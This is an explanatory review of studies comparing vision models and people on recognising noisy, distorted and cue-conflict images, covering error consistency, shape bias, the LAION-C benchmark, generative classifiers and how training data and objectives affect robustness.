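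One of the models, Noisy Student, learned from 300 million pictures that another network had labelled. Another, CLIP, learned to match 400 million web pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The human figures in this table come from Wolff and colleagues:

| Observer | Training pictures | Accuracy over the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
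|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 72% | 0.43 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.17 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, large training set | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.24 |

The best models were more accurate than people on twelve of the sets, including white noise. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. Most of these contain little useful texture, so in 2021 people were ahead mainly where recognition depends on shape.

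The volunteers saw each picture only briefly, as in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and might have done better with more time. The averages exclude the noise levels at which people scored below 20%, so they don't cover extremely heavy noise.

The models' errors remained unlike people's. More accurate models made more human-like errors only on the five sets where people outperformed the models, not on the other twelve. This is partly because the maximum possible error consistency drops as two observers' accuracies move apart, so it falls as a model's accuracy rises further above people's. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency over all 17 sets is 0.67, for a model with an accuracy of 67%, and that the maximum falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

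Accuracy probably does not fully explain Noisy Student's low score, because a later model with 80% accuracy reached 0.26. The training images also seem to matter. When tested on stylised images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.56 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.09 with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar images learn the same shortcuts.

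### Distortions that are rare on the web

Web image collections include grainy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs, so training on them probably exposes a model to most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. A high score on that benchmark therefore no longer demonstrates robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, but it can still show whether the model matches people, who have also seen many poor-quality pictures.

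Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, give three reasons to think that ImageNet-C has become familiar to modern models. First, they searched LAION, a very large collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found examples resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. Second, modern models had similar, high scores on ImageNet-C but differed widely on the paper's new test set, LAION-C. Third, they compared the statistics of CLIP's features for each test set with those for LAION. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C, and a larger distance means the pictures are less similar. The second reason is the weakest, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

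The new test, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions at five strengths, applied to ImageNet validation pictures from 16 categories:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
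- Geometric shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.

Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures and earned a bonus for high accuracy. They could look at each picture for 2.5 seconds, so a short glimpse can't explain their errors. Each student saw only two of the distortions, which leaves about six people per distortion. The table compares them with the largest EVA model (a vision transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures), with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with a modern recipe:

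| Distortion | People, average | Best volunteer | EVA | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
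| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

EVA's lead over people comes almost entirely from three distortions. On the checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers, EVA averaged 77% and people 39%. On the other three, which break up contours across the whole picture, EVA averaged 58% and people 55%. The geometric shapes and stickers also resemble EVA's training, in which parts of the image were hidden. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that models then use what remains of the background. This helps recognition but has little to do with the object's shape.

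Networks trained only on ImageNet still do worse than people. Even with a modern training recipe, the ResNet-50 scored less than half as high as people and was close to chance on stickers.

The distorted images still contained enough information for recognition, since a large vision transformer trained on them averaged between 67% and 98% on each distortion. None of the six distortions is pixel noise, so LAION-C can't show how well web-trained models would handle noise absent from their training data. Testing that would require a model trained on a web collection with the noisy images removed.

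### Vision-language models in 2026

GPT-4o is now several generations old. Newer models that answer questions about pictures are probably more robust, but apparently no published test compares the strongest models of 2026 with people on the same noisy pictures.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 25 open models under noise, blur, compression and occlusion, each at five levels, on tasks such as reading text and charts. It had no human volunteers, and its main question was whether models can predict their own failures. They did this badly. For blur, 23 of the 25 overestimated how much their accuracy would drop.

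Current models can still have trouble with global form. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether they can combine local cues into a larger whole. On one set of 60 items, two people averaged 67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%. Two people are a small sample, but the average across all volunteers and all 120 items was similar, at 66%. However, the best model beat people on one family of items, 88% to 71%.

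*GestaltBench* tests the perception of form, not robustness to noise. Its results, together with older evidence that large models beat people under white noise, suggest that a model can be good at recognising objects in noise without being good at assembling a global shape. But nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

### Shape bias since 2023

In 2021 no model had reached the human shape bias of 96%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported a record shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer far larger than earlier ones.

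Image generators soon passed it. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, turned programs that draw pictures from text into classifiers. For two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the method works like this:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Ask the generator to remove the noise, guided by a phrase such as "a bad photo of a dog". Repeat this for every category.
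3. Measure how far each restored picture is from the original.
4. Repeat with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest weighted average distance.

The weight is e^(−7t), where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). At t = 0.5 the weight is about 0.03, so the answer depends mostly on restorations from light noise. The third generator, Parti, builds pictures piece by piece and can directly calculate how probable a picture is for each phrase.

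Jaini and colleagues tested all three on the same 17 sets of pictures:

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one phrase per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrases per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Vision transformer, 14 million pictures | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
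| ResNet-50, ordinary | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with the generators' kind of noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| The same training, with noise in the test too | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Across these ten rows, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy is only +0.13. The transformer trained on 14 million pictures is about as accurate as people but has less than half their shape bias. Training ResNet-50 with noise nearly tripled its shape bias but raised its accuracy over the 17 sets by only one point, though the gain on noise itself may be larger than this average. Neither result fits well with the idea that a human-like shape bias produces human-like robustness, but the cue-conflict score may not capture all of a model's use of shape.

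Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's 99% shape bias than the idea that learning to generate pictures leads to human-like vision. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the test pictures for an ordinary large CLIP model in the same way and enlarged them again, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91% and its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35. A Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels raised shape bias to the human level and error consistency to 0.37, higher than Imagen's. A blur of 3 pixels gave a ResNet-101 a shape bias of 80% without retraining.

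This blur roughly matches how the eye and early visual system blur a picture shown for 200 milliseconds, so some of the difference between people and models may come from how much detail reaches each. Without the blur, the same CLIP model was more accurate than people (78% against 72%) despite its much lower shape bias.

### More data, more parameters or a different objective

Robustness and shape bias have both risen since the 2010s, but the models also changed in other ways over the same period. They now have more training data, more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), newer designs and different objectives (the tasks that training rewards).

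The evidence most clearly links robustness to the amount of training data. In a statistical model that Geirhos and colleagues fitted to their 52 results, large training sets were strongly associated with accuracy on altered pictures, while using a transformer instead of a convolutional network gave no significant advantage by itself. Versions of ResNet-50 scored 55.9% after training on 1.3 million pictures, 65.4% with 14 million and 67.7% with 940 million, so most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase. The versions also differ in their labels and training methods, so the amount of data may not explain all of the gain.

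Changing the training objective often did little for robustness. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, was unusually robust to noise and low contrast. But networks trained with labels and the same augmentations did just as well, so its advantage came from the augmentations. To find out why CLIP was robust, Geirhos and colleagues relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this brought no improvement. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 also did poorly on most distortions, so learning to match images with captions is not enough either.

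Shape bias follows a less regular pattern and doesn't always rise with model size. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared two related CLIP models and found that the one with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than the one with 5 billion but had a significantly lower shape bias. CLIP models built on ResNets also had a much lower shape bias than those built on transformers, so design evidently matters.

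The wording of the categories may also affect shape bias. In the table above, the same kind of CLIP model has a shape bias of 80% with one phrase and 57% with 80 phrases, but is more accurate with the 80. The 2024 paper found no significant difference between three ways of wording the categories, including a set of 80 phrases. It didn't use "a bad photo of" as its single phrase, which might explain the disagreement.

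### CLIP in the course of training

Tracking one model through training avoids comparing models with different designs. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of a CLIP model from its random starting weights to the 65th pass through the data. They measured texture bias on the cue-conflict images, and noise sensitivity as the share of accuracy the model lost when Gaussian noise was added to small photographs from 100 classes.

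The model's reliance on texture and its sensitivity to noise both peaked early and then declined, as the model came to rely more on shape. The two curves correlate at +0.62. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that both trends share an underlying mechanism, in which the model moves from simple visual features to more abstract ones.

A shared time course is weak evidence of cause, because almost any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. For example, if texture bias falls from 80 to 60, 50, 45 and 43 while noise sensitivity falls from 70 to 66, 55, 50 and 38, the two series have a correlation of +0.88. But texture bias falls most at the beginning and noise sensitivity at the end, and the correlation between their step-by-step changes is −0.59. If a change in shape use caused the change in robustness, the two should also speed up and slow down together, perhaps with a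 delay.

Noise sensitivity may have another explanation. The study also compared the model's features with people's ratings of how badly various distortions spoil a picture. The match was closest early in training, and over the course of training it followed noise sensitivity more closely (+0.84) than texture bias did. A model whose features register every visible distortion will suffer from noise. Learning to ignore distortions could make it robust whether it recognises objects by shape or by texture.

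Training CLIP on central crops could test this. Central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias in experiments by Hermann and colleagues, so they might make CLIP's texture bias fall earlier. If its noise sensitivity then also fell earlier, that would be evidence for the shape hypothesis. If only the texture bias fell earlier, the similar curves would probably be a coincidence of training.

### More accurate but less like people

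Some researchers think that models no longer become more human-like as they improve. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects. For years, more accurate networks also predicted the neurons' activity better. The trend reversed at an ImageNet accuracy of about 70%, where the best network explained roughly half the variance in the neurons' responses.

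They found a similar reversal in the parts of an image that networks use. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise the object. The parts used by an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched these marks best. More accurate networks matched less well, partly because those networks used backgrounds and even watermarks.

Linsley and colleagues used clean photographs, so their results don't bear directly on noise. They do show that robustness and likeness to people don't always go together. EVA-02, a close relative of the model that led on LAION-C, predicted the monkey neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. Adversarially trained networks, by contrast, use more human-like parts of a photograph, but Geirhos and colleagues confirmed that they cope poorly with random degradations.

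Whether models are becoming less like people depends on the measure. CLIP and ViT-22B make more human-like errors than the ordinary ResNet-50, and blurring the input makes CLIP's errors even more human-like. The decline is also not inevitable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts of a picture that people had marked, the networks predicted the monkey neurons' responses better as well.

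The objective could be part of the reason for the differences, but generators and classifiers usually differ in data and design too. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective alone. They trained eleven networks of one design to maximise a mixture of two scores:

total = α · r · (how probable the network makes real pictures) + (1 − α) · (how well it labels them)

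Here r keeps the two parts comparable in strength. At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only which pictures are likely.

Shape bias rose steadily with α, to about 70%. Since all the networks received pictures in the same form, shrinking the input can't explain this rise, although it may explain most of Imagen's score. Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that local texture is often enough to label a picture, but judging whether a whole picture is probable requires attention to its overall structure. The comparison is slightly confounded, because generative training also exposes the network to artificial examples it produces by a partly random process.

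Agreement with people's errors on distorted pictures, by contrast, peaked when α was between about 0.5 and 0.6, so above that range a higher shape bias went with less human-like errors. On the other tests, which included judging gloss and matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, the best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. These networks would also be useful for testing the shape hypothesis under noise, because their shape bias varies while their design and training photographs stay the same. That test would require separate accuracy figures for white and correlated noise, not just an average over many distortions.
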